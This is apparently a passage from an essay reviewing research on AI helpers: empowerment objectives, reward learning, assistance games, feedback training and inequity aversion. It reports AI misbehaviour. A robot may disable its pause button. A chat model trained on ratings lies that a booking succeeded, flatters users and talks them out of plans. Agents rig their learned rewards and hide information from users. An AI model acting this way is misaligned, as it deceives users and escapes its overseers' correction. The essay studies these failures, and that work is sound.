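Heitzig and Potham have since built a measure of that kind. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, begin with a wide set of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, the robot estimates V(g), the probability that he would achieve it if he tried, given his knowledge, his habits and his tendency to make mistakes. His power is

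W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ is usually 2. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable options. Two outcomes he can bring about for certain give 1 bit, while four that he can each achieve half the time give 0.

Heitzig and Potham's measure deals with the problem of the box. Suppose the box offers eight futures and the person can't tell which action leads to which. Klyubin's measure gives 3 bits. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, he has a one in eight chance of getting whichever future he wants. Squaring that chance and summing over the eight futures gives 8 × 1/64 = 1/8, so his power is log₂(1/8) = −3 bits. The robot would score higher if it labelled the buttons. It would also limit the number of options, because someone who makes mistakes benefits less from a very long menu.

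In a small test grid, a locked door stood between a simulated human and his goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without any information about which cell he wanted to reach. This is encouraging, but what he wanted never conflicted with how many cells he could reach in this grid.

For harder cases, Heitzig and Potham's equations predict behaviour that the robot in the grid didn't show. The robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if they would achieve more of their goals that way. If it has a pause button and a destroy button, it will generally enable only the pause button, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone, and a robot that considers itself very empowering might disable the pause button too. It will provide the means of self-harm only if it thinks the person is rational enough and very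 unlikely to use them. It may ask people to confirm an irreversible command more than once, partly because the choice stays open while it waits. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. On the shared-cause view, this is the problem, because the objective itself gives the robot a reason to control the people it helps.

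This measure gives the helper less reason to change what people want. The robot assumes that a person's goals may change at any time and draws them at random from the whole set of possible goals. It never uses the elderly man's actual preference, so persuading him to prefer the kitchen to the garden would not raise its score. His beliefs and competence still affect the score, so the robot can gain by changing those.

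In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) rebuild the objective from explicit axioms. One requires that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total. Another requires that some losses to one person cannot be made up by any gain to an equally powerful person. The robot's model of human behaviour is fixed in advance and doesn't respond to the robot's secret plans, but what people do still depends on the state of the world, which the robot's past actions have influenced. The robot's decisions can therefore still affect its objective by changing what the person is able to do. Heitzig and Potham leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

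### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

Ellis and colleagues apply empowerment to a more ordinary helper, a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Such assistants often start well but then write too much, making decisions that the programmer wanted to make himself. He accepts a long block of code and then spends a few minutes repairing it.

Their method, Empower, picks a random point in a finished program and uses a language model to estimate how likely the text after that point is, given the text before it. It takes the longest stretch from that point whose overall probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop. So the assistant learns to write the predictable parts and hand over when there is a real choice to make.

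The entropy of what a programmer types next is an upper limit on the effective empowerment of typing it, because the text can't carry more information about the finished program than it contains. Predictable text has low entropy, so the programmer loses little control by letting the assistant write it. This part of the argument is sound. But the method never measures whether the programmer has more influence afterwards, and Ellis and colleagues call their entropy estimate a rough approximation.

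In the user study, 18 people worked on Python problems with two assistants, without knowing which was which. Seventy-eight per cent said they would rather use Empower (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of Empower's suggestions, against 6.18 per cent of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. Sixty-one per cent found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but in a group this small that result could easily be chance.

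The other assistant was the same language model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. People may prefer an assistant that interrupts less and stops when it is unsure, whatever theory led to its training. The simulated tests had stronger comparisons, including models trained on stretches of fixed or random length. In those tests, Empower raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a trained baseline.

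Empower is interesting for the shared-cause view because the programs it measures exist before training starts, and a fixed model scores them. The assistant's suggestions can't change the programs or their scores, so its decisions can't affect its training signal through the programmer. It can't learn to make programmers more predictable or to steer them away from difficult designs, because neither would have improved its score. This is the uninfluenceable process described in the earlier section, applied to options instead of goals.

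The cut has drawbacks. The assistant learns from somebody's past programs and not from the person it is helping. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes the training data as human-written text, but in the 2025 version another language model, Gemma, wrote all 4,138 solutions. The method can also teach only one kind of help, which is finishing what someone was about to write. A robot trained this way might learn to hold the garden door on mornings when the man always goes out, but it wouldn't discover that it could clear the path.

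The path could also partly reopen if developers later retrained the assistant on programs that people had written with its help, because its earlier suggestions would have shaped the new data. Programmers might drift towards more predictable code, and the assistant would then take over longer stretches of it. The assistant would still have no incentive to cause this, as long as training gave it no credit for its effect on the later data, but the programmers would still have changed how they write code.

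### Control, or a short horizon?

The dead-end scenario passes the first of the three tests. The helper's position affects where the leader can go, which in turn affects the helper's reward. The same causal path exists in Assistance via Empowerment and in both of Heitzig and Potham's objectives, but not in Empower's training.

The blocking also appears to use the path. If the measure of the leader's choice had been fixed at a constant, the helper would have had no reason to stand in the corridor. In the case of the unopened door, the helper gained nothing from the leader being stuck, but it didn't look far enough ahead to see the benefit of opening the door. The blocking is therefore control of the leader, while the unopened door is neglect, though a short horizon plays a part in both.

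Franzmeyer and colleagues didn't run the third test, in which designers cut the path. They lengthened the horizon, and the blocking stopped with the path still in place. This is good evidence for the proxy-specific view, since changing how the helper counted options was enough to stop the blocking. The horizon determined how much the helper gained by blocking, and when it was long enough, the helper gained more by staying away. Still, at the short horizon the helper was controlling the leader for reward, even if the short horizon was the cause.

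The repair worked because the leader could walk back out of the corridor. Suppose the passage in the worked example has a one-way gate, so that the leader can never return to the room once he enters. Even with a long horizon, the helper now scores 1 bit if he enters and 3 bits if it blocks him. It scores highest, at 3.3 bits, if it leaves the gate open and talks him out of using it, because all ten cells then stay within his reach. A longer horizon makes this worse, since the helper counts the loss for longer. This is a simple case of Steiner's objection, and an example in which the leader's policy was frozen could not have shown it.

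The nearest thing to a test is a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on the moon. According to a commenter on Cannell's essay, Du and colleagues added an empowerment term to the reward of a copilot that helped the player steer. The copilot made landings easier when the term had the right weight, but when the weight was too high it overrode the player and hovered, since a craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground. Cannell replies that the game is too short, and that a helper maximising empowerment would land if fuel were limited and the player had years of life ahead after landing. That may well be true of the moon lander, where landing safely leads to more options later, but a longer horizon wouldn't help someone who wanted to land somewhere he could never leave.

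## Does a helper that infers goals gain by changing them?

A helper that infers the elderly man's goals would act on his wish to go to his garden, while one that only counts options would ignore it. The first helper would hold open a one-way gate if he wanted something on the other side. But it has to learn what he wants from what he does, and its own actions affect what he does. Whether it gains by influencing him depends on how the designer uses the inferred goal.

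### Working back from a turn in the hall

A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. An observer can reason in reverse, from the actions to a goal that would explain them. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum called this inverse planning in a 2009 paper on how people understand one another's actions.

The reverse step uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

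P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the action, and P(action | goal) is how likely someone with that goal is to take that action. P(action) is the total probability of the action across all the goals.

Suppose the man wants either the garden or the kitchen when he comes out of his bedroom, and the helper considers them equally likely. The back door is to the right and the kitchen is to the left. He turns right nine times in ten when he wants the garden, and three times in ten when he wants the kitchen, perhaps because he looks at the weather first. When he turns right this morning, the helper's probability that he wants the garden rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. If he wants the same thing tomorrow and turns right again, it rises to 0.9.

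The "nine times in ten" has to come from a model of how well he plans. In the Boltzmann model, a common choice, a person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to him and β measures how reliably he picks the best action. He makes more mistakes when two actions are close in value. If the model is wrong about him, the inference will be wrong too. For example, a man with a sore hip may turn left only because there is a chair that way.

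The helper can turn its estimate into a reward by weighting each goal's value by its probability. If the garden has a probability of 0.75 and each goal is worth 1, the expected reward is 0.75 for getting him to the garden and 0.25 for getting him to the kitchen, so the helper clears the garden path.

### An armchair in the way

A designer can treat this estimate as evidence about the reward or as the reward itself.

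Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats a person's behavior as evidence of what they want. The person and the machine share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) represents the unknown part as a parameter θ that stays the same throughout. If θ represents a man's wish to reach the garden, the helper earns its reward when he gets there, whatever it believed along the way, so it has a reason to find out what he wants. The paper cites an experiment in which neural networks playing a game of this kind developed their own ways of seeking information and answering questions.

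In the alternative design, the helper is rewarded for achieving whatever goal it infers. Suppose the helper can always get the man to the kitchen, but can get him to the garden on only six mornings in ten because of the ice and his stiff knees. Suppose it can also push an armchair across the hall before he gets up, so that he has to turn left.

If the reward depends on what he actually wants, using the armchair is a mistake. The helper knows that the chair made him turn left, so it learns nothing from the turn, and the two goals remain equally likely. Its best option is to take him to the kitchen, for an expected reward of 0.5. If it leaves the hall clear, he turns right with probability 0.6. The helper then heads for the garden and expects a reward of 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.45, where 0.75 is the probability that he wants the garden and 0.6 is the expected reward for heading there if he does. He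 turns left with probability 0.4, which makes the kitchen 0.875 likely, and the helper takes him there for an expected reward of 0.875. The average over the two turns is 0.62.

Now suppose the reward is based on the inferred goal, and the inference ignores the armchair. When the man turns left, the inferred probability that he wants to go to the kitchen is 0.875, so the helper earns a reward of 0.875 for taking him there.

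| What the helper earns reward for | Hall left clear | Armchair in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The goal the man actually has | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| The goal the inference produces | 0.62 | 0.875 |

The numbers are invented, but the reason for the difference is general. A helper that interferes loses information under the first reward and makes the man look easier to satisfy under the second.

An engineer could correct the inference to allow for the armchair, and this trick would stop working. But the helper could then talk the man out of going to the garden. If he really came to prefer the kitchen, a perfectly accurate inference would identify the kitchen as his goal, and the helper would receive more reward than before. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the helper gains nothing by persuading him, because θ is still the garden. This relies on the assumption that what he wants never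 changes, and reward functions that change over time raise other problems.

It isn't always obvious which design a proposal uses. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) proposes an algorithm in which a language model writes a message, predicts the other person's reply by putting itself in that person's place, and learns from the reward it predicts the person would get. A message that left the person easier to please would raise that prediction, even though Hewson's definition of kindness, maximising other people's reward, sounds like the first design. Hewson hasn't tested the method and leaves open how to infer other people's reward functions. He also acknowledges that a model able to simulate other people's thoughts could use that ability to manipulate them.

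### What a faithful helper might hide

A helper that shares the man's reward can still control what he sees. Emmons and colleagues study games in which neither the person nor the assistant can see everything. They say that an assistant interferes with observations if another action available to it would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person more information.

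Sharing the person's reward can make the assistant more open. In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a machine whose log is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would be worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant switches on the log first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. An assistant that shares her reward therefore switches on the log, even though the log may reveal its failure. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Lang and others, which showed that training on human feedback can give a system an incentive to hide error messages.

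But an assistant may also interfere because it knows something it can't tell the person it helps. Suppose she is choosing among ten versions of a program, and only the assistant can see which ones won't work with her other software. Its best strategy is to hide those versions, so that whatever she picks will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to interfere in this way if it can send her messages freely, but they doubt that this settles the matter in practice, because messages take time and people misunderstand them. They also note that if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one.

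An assistant may also interfere to find out what a person wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. She strongly prefers either ordinary processors or graphics processors, but the assistant doesn't know which. So it makes one of the computers look as if it has a graphics processor, sees which one she picks, and uses what it learned when it has to choose for her later. A helper could do the same by telling the elderly man that an icy path was clear, to see whether he would go out, and using what it learned in the spring. The incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant what she prefers.

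The remaining incentive comes from human error. Suppose a person is choosing between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary tells her which is better, and the full manual also tells her by how much. With only the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she picks it 98.2 per cent of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she picks correctly 73.1 per cent of the time when the difference is small and 99.9 per cent when it is large, for an average of 3.86. The assistant therefore withholds the manual. This result relies heavily on the Boltzmann model, since a real person could read the manual and ignore the amounts.

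Emmons and colleagues prefer to call this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about how likely things are. An elderly man is unlikely to know his robot's policy, and he would probably call the story about the icy path a lie.

These results complicate the shared-cause view. The helper's reward is what the person actually wants, not a proxy for it, and the helper still has reasons to control what she sees. But she ends up better off on average by her own standards in all three cases, and in two of them the helper has no need to interfere once the two can talk to each other. That makes this harder to call a failure of care than the armchair case.

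### The child who picks a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of what goes wrong when the reward is whatever the agent learns. The agent learns its reward function while maximising it, so it can act to influence what it learns.

In one example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever reward function that parent names. The banker's reward function is easy to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's is harder and yields 1.

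Let h be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and R a reward function. A learning process is a rule that gives P(R | h), the probability of each reward function after each history. The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the reward function, so that the agent can only discover it. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ), for each possible environment μ, such that

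P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the environments. The agent's actions affect what it observes, and therefore what it believes about μ, but they don't affect μ. If the child's parents always agree with each other, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the expected result of learning. This means that the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. If each parent is equally likely to answer "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the average is half the banker's reward function and half the doctor's whichever parent the child asks.

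But the child can still influence it. Suppose the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". These answers can't both be facts about what the child should be in the same world, so the child isn't just discovering something that was already settled.

A process that fails this condition is *riggable*. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick a career by picking which parent to ask, and asks the mother.

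Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player that is assigned White or Black by coin toss and normally earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards so that it earns reward if its side loses. Whether or not it swaps, it has a one in two chance of being rewarded for a White win, so the process is unriggable. It swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

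They also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, so the two lead to the same best behaviour. An agent could therefore behave exactly like the chess player that loses on purpose because someone else gave it the wrong target. Being uninfluenceable guarantees only that the agent didn't choose its own goal, which may still be a bad one.

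An agent with a riggable learning process may also choose an action that lowers its reward whichever goal it ends up with. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career follows. A future banker would get 10 by asking the father and 9 by asking the mother, and a future doctor would get 1 by asking the father and 0 by asking the mother. The child still asks the mother, because her answer leads to banking and a reward of 9, while the father's leads to medicine and a reward of 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that any riggable process would lead to it under some relabelling of the reward functions.

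### A letter from a world without the agent

Armstrong and colleagues propose a repair that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward function in an envelope. The agent can't affect the contents if someone sealed the envelope an hour ago, but if someone will fill it an hour from now, the agent can write its own reward function and put that in. The repair is to tell the agent to maximise the reward function someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own, but doing so gives it no information about what that person would have written.

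Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a grid of four squares by three, using Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each state. The money for a banker is one square north of the agent, and the stethoscope for a doctor is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and if it asks neither, its reward is the average of the two reward functions. The counterfactual agent's reward is what the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. They ran the training 1,000 times for each arrangement of the parents' answers.

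| What the parents would answer | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to give either answer | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
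| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but it doesn't get the banker's reward function until she says it. So it makes a pointless trip, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

The second row is the most relevant to a helper. The agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but as long as it asks neither, half its reward comes from the banker's function, so it avoids them and takes the money. A household robot with this fault might know that the man wanted his garden and still keep out of the room so that he couldn't say so. More accurate inference wouldn't help, because the agent isn't wrong about anything. The third row is weaker evidence, because the parents disagree there and the standard agent does badly only if the mother is right, which is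 how Armstrong and colleagues set up the comparison.

The counterfactual agent has none of these faults. This is a direct example of the third test, in which designers cut the path and the failure disappears, but it comes from a very small world where the designers could say exactly what would have happened otherwise. In a real house, someone would need to define "asking". Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is awkward because the man ought to be able to correct his helper. What he would have wanted without the helper may be sad too, since with no one to steady him on the step, he might have given up on the garden years ago.

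### Learning to please a simulated user

Developers often train language models by collecting people's judgements of the models' answers, training a second model to predict those judgements, and using its predictions as the reward. They can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that ordinary users leave. The measured state is then approval, and the model is rewarded for it however it was produced. If the account so far is right, such a model should learn to obtain approval in ways that don't benefit the user.

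Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. Training then made replies like those in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and those in the lowest-rated sixteenth less likely. The conversations started from about 128,000 different situations in four settings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four, but the model raised its ratings in different ways.

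In the therapy setting, users wanted to drink, steal or gamble, and gave high ratings to a model that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. It told one pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to sell medicine from work was clever. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme. Both behaviors are mainly flattery, because the model got better ratings by endorsing wishes or opinions that users already had.

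In the advice setting, users were undecided about choices such as whether to try smoking. After the model replied, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead. Users who went ahead had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which raised its ratings by getting users to go ahead much more often.

The booking setting is closest to the elderly man's situation. The user wants a ticket, the booking tool fails, and the user rates the model poorly if it admits this. The model learned to lie and say the booking had gone through. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants a ticket won't mind that the model couldn't get one, just as the elderly man won't mind that the door is stuck if he no longer wants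 to go out to the garden.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users sensible, leaving only a few who would reward bad advice. Even when those few were 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else proper advice. In another version, half the users were exploitable but the opening messages didn't reveal which, so the model had to find out as it talked. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of those with other users. In a further version, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to use that too.

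This is good evidence that the model gave harmful advice for the sake of the rating, since it mostly didn't give the advice when that wouldn't have improved the rating. The result also suggests that a helper in someone's home would be at greater risk of this fault than a model trained on paid raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A household robot would have years to study the one person it has to please.

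The attempts to correct the behaviour only partly worked. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour made little difference in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about the ticket and instead talked users out of wanting one. The shared-cause view predicts this result when engineers block one trick but leave the reward unchanged. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models.

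When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They don't take this as proof of what the model was doing, since written reasoning can be a poor guide to how a model reaches its answer. But an engineer who read the reasoning to check whether a helper cared about the man might be wrongly reassured.

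The experiments show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. The users were simulated, the booking tool always failed, and the designers decided in advance that users who took up smoking would enjoy it. The designers had therefore built in a way for the model to gain by changing users' behaviour. Harmful behaviour also increased in larger models from a different family, up to 27 billion parameters, so a quirk of one small model is unlikely to explain the results.

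The experiments also did not show a model changing anyone's lasting preferences. The conversations had only one or two exchanges, and training became unstable when Williams and colleagues tried up to ten. They call what they found "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, longer-lasting changes to a person's preferences or values.

### Real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such influence on real people. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that his beliefs are false, his value judgements aren't authentically his own, or his actions don't fit his values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the study covers 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest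 on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They found severe potential to distort a person's beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

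They also looked for signs of actual harm. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, where people had, for example, acted on a conspiracy theory that the assistant had endorsed, and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some of the people in this second group had sent messages that the assistant wrote for them and later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking advice may never come back to say so.

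Sharma and colleagues found no cases of distorted value judgements. This finding bears most directly on whether helpers change people's goals, and it doesn't support the idea that they do. It isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because a change in someone's values would probably take many conversations, and the researchers could see only one at a time.

In the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, the risk most often came from the assistant agreeing with what the user already thought. Users usually asked for this agreement and built on it, and their beliefs tended to grow more elaborate as the conversation went on. Flattery is therefore harder to distinguish from influence here than in the simulated therapy sessions, because repeated agreement may turn a user's initial suspicion into a belief.

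Users also seemed to like these conversations, giving a higher share of thumbs-up than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering one. Training on user ratings or on such a model's preferences could therefore reward disempowering behaviour, but the study can't show that the behaviour arose this way. Sharma and colleagues note that people may have a strong wish to defer, in which case they would give high ratings to any assistant that let them. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unknown, since the kind of people leaving ratings may have changed.

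### If someone had fixed the target

Under cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, nothing the helper does can change the man's goal, θ, so no directed path runs from its decisions through his goal to its reward. It therefore has no instrumental control incentive on his goal, and the weak version of the shared-cause view is false of this design. There are still paths through what he sees and does, so a faithful helper might still lie about the ice. When the reward is the inferred goal or the user's actual rating, there is a path through the measured state. The simulated therapy sessions are good evidence that a trained model uses this path, but the study of real conversations can't settle whether it does.

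Nobody seems to have run the third test on a language model trained on ratings. Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks suggests how. The developer would train a model of each user's ratings beforehand, freeze it, and use its predictions as the reward.

This would probably stop the model from talking users out of their trips. Before the conversation, the user wanted to go to New York, so a rating predicted from that wish would be low for an assistant that discouraged her. This should also remove the reason to push undecided users into smoking, because the higher ratings came from the pleasure they felt afterwards, which a prediction from their earlier state wouldn't include.

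In the therapy sessions, by contrast, the exploitable users wanted encouragement before the model said anything. A frozen prediction of their ratings would still be high for an encouraging reply, so the model would still learn to give one. It would probably still learn to lie about the ticket too, since anyone who couldn't see the error would have been pleased to hear that the booking had gone through.

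If this is right, the failures in these experiments have two causes. Some depend on the model's influence over what the user wants or does, and the shared-cause view explains these well. Others happen because a rating is a poor measure of someone's good even when nobody has tampered with it, and the proxy-specific view explains these better. Flattery counts as shaping by definition, because approval is part of the measured state, so a defender of the shared-cause view could claim that it fits that view too. But if it did, cutting the path through the user should stop the flattery, and it probably wouldn't.

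The case for a shared cause is stronger for inferred goals. The armchair and the child who avoids both parents are failures of agents that may know exactly what the right answer is, and in the grid the fault went away when the designers held the target constant, without improving the agent's knowledge. An engineer who wanted to stop a helper from talking the man out of his garden would therefore do better to hold constant what its reward refers to than to improve its guesses. But the helper would then ignore any later change of mind, including one he reached entirely on his own.

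## Does a dislike of inequality reward control over the other agent?

A helper that dislikes inequality compares how well the elderly man is doing with how well it is doing, and loses reward when the two differ. It doesn't need to know whether he wants the garden or the kitchen. It can close the gap between them by raising his payoff, but also by lowering his or its own, and the formula determines which earns more reward.

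### Guilt and envy

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people in experiments often share money they could keep, and sometimes pay to punish someone who doesn't share. For two people, i and j, with payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, they give person i the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. The first, whose size α sets, applies when i is behind and works roughly like envy. The second, whose size β sets, applies when i is ahead and works roughly like guilt. Only the guilt term could count as care, because only it gives a helper a reason to want a worse-off person to gain.

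Suppose the helper has 10, the other agent has 4, and β is 0.6. The helper's utility is 10 − 0.6 × 6, or 6.4. If it hands over 3, both have 7 and its utility is 7. If it destroys 6 of its own, both have 4 and its utility is 4. Giving raises the helper's utility whenever β is above 0.5, since each unit given lowers its payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2. Destroying its own payoff would raise its utility only if β were above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt exclude as implausible in people.

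Now suppose the helper has 4, the other has 10, and α is 0.8.

| What the helper does | Helper's payoff | Other's payoff | Helper's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 10 | −0.8 |
| Spends 1 to destroy 6 of the other's | 3 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Gives the other 2 more, at no cost to itself | 4 | 12 | −2.4 |

The helper does best by harming the other agent, and helping leaves the helper worse off even when it gives up nothing. Fehr and Schmidt show that a person who is behind will give up 1 unit of payoff if this lowers the other person's payoff by more than (1 + α)/α, which is 2.25 here. They put no upper limit on α, and at α = 4 the threshold is only 1.25.

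The formula was meant to describe people, and people do behave this way. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who refuses a fifth of the money gives up 0.2 of it to make the other player lose 0.8. Under the formula, anyone with an α above one third would refuse that offer. In experiments, people often reject low offers, and hardly anyone offers less than a fifth.

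This harm depends on the other agent's payoff, as the shared-cause view requires, but it falls on the better-off agent rather than the one in need. In a home, the same person could be both. Suppose the designer scores a helper by the chores it finishes and the man it helps by how much he enjoys his morning, both out of ten. On a slow day, the helper has 4 while the man, out in his garden, has 10. He still needs an arm to lean on at the step, but the helper would gain by jamming the garden door, because spoiling his morning would narrow the gap between their scores.

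### Apples and fines

The formula applies to a single round in which everyone is paid at once. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for reinforcement learning, where agents earn rewards at different moments. They gave each agent a running total, e, which fades with time:

eₜ = γλeₜ₋₁ + rₜ

Here r is the reward at the current step, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. Each agent sees everyone's running total and applies the envy and guilt terms to these totals at every step, averaging over the other agents.

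The penalty for eating an apple therefore recurs at later steps. If γλ is 0.9, an apple worth 1 adds 1 to the agent's running total when the agent eats it, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the one after, and these amounts sum to 10 over all steps. With β at 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of everyone loses about 0.5 in guilt for that apple, ignoring discounting. If γλ were 0.96, it would lose 1.25, which is more than the apple is worth, and would do better to leave it alone. So an agent may still waste its own payoff even when β is far below 1.

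Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on two games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if an agent clears waste from a separate stretch of water, and clearing waste earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in a patch the agents have stripped bare. In both games, an agent can fire a beam that subtracts 1 from its own reward and 50 from its target's. The best overall settings were α = 5 and β = 0.05.

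In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleared large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more than selfish agents did. Hughes and colleagues argue that clearing waste was the fastest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, because it gave the others more apples to eat. This looks quite like care, since the agent raised its reward by making the others better off.

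Envy made no useful difference in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent among five kept the apples growing by fining agents that took too many. The fining beam takes 50 reward from its target and 1 from the agent that fires it. Under the two-player formula, it is worth firing at anyone far enough ahead once α is above about 0.02, so an α of 5 gave the envious agent a very strong incentive to fire. The group ate many more apples than selfish agents did but lost much of the gain to fines. Hughes and colleagues call this cooperation "grossly inefficient".

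These fines are control over another agent, and they did the group good. They don't tell us whether an envious agent would lower someone's payoff when nobody benefits. Hughes and colleagues tested this in an appendix, in three small games where two agents sit in separate rooms and affect each other only by pressing a button:

- In Take apples, the agent on the left starts with twice as many apples as the one on the right. The agent on the right can remove all the apples that the other hasn't yet eaten.
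- In Give apples, the agent on the left again has twice as many, and can add apples to the other room at no cost to itself.
- In Dictate apples, the agent on the left has all the apples and can send those it hasn't eaten to the other room.

Selfish agents had no reason to press the button in any of these games. Envious agents pressed it in Take apples, although this gained them no apples. Agents with the guilt term pressed it significantly more often than selfish agents in the other two games, even in Dictate apples, where giving could only reduce what they ate.

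Later results for guilt are less encouraging. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that groups with only the guilt term earned less than selfish ones, 431.7 against 484.4 in Cleanup and 494.7 against 622.2 in Harvest. They were promoting a rival method, ran only five experiments per method in Harvest, and didn't tune the settings. This is therefore weak evidence that guilt does harm, but it suggests that the benefit depends on details of the training.

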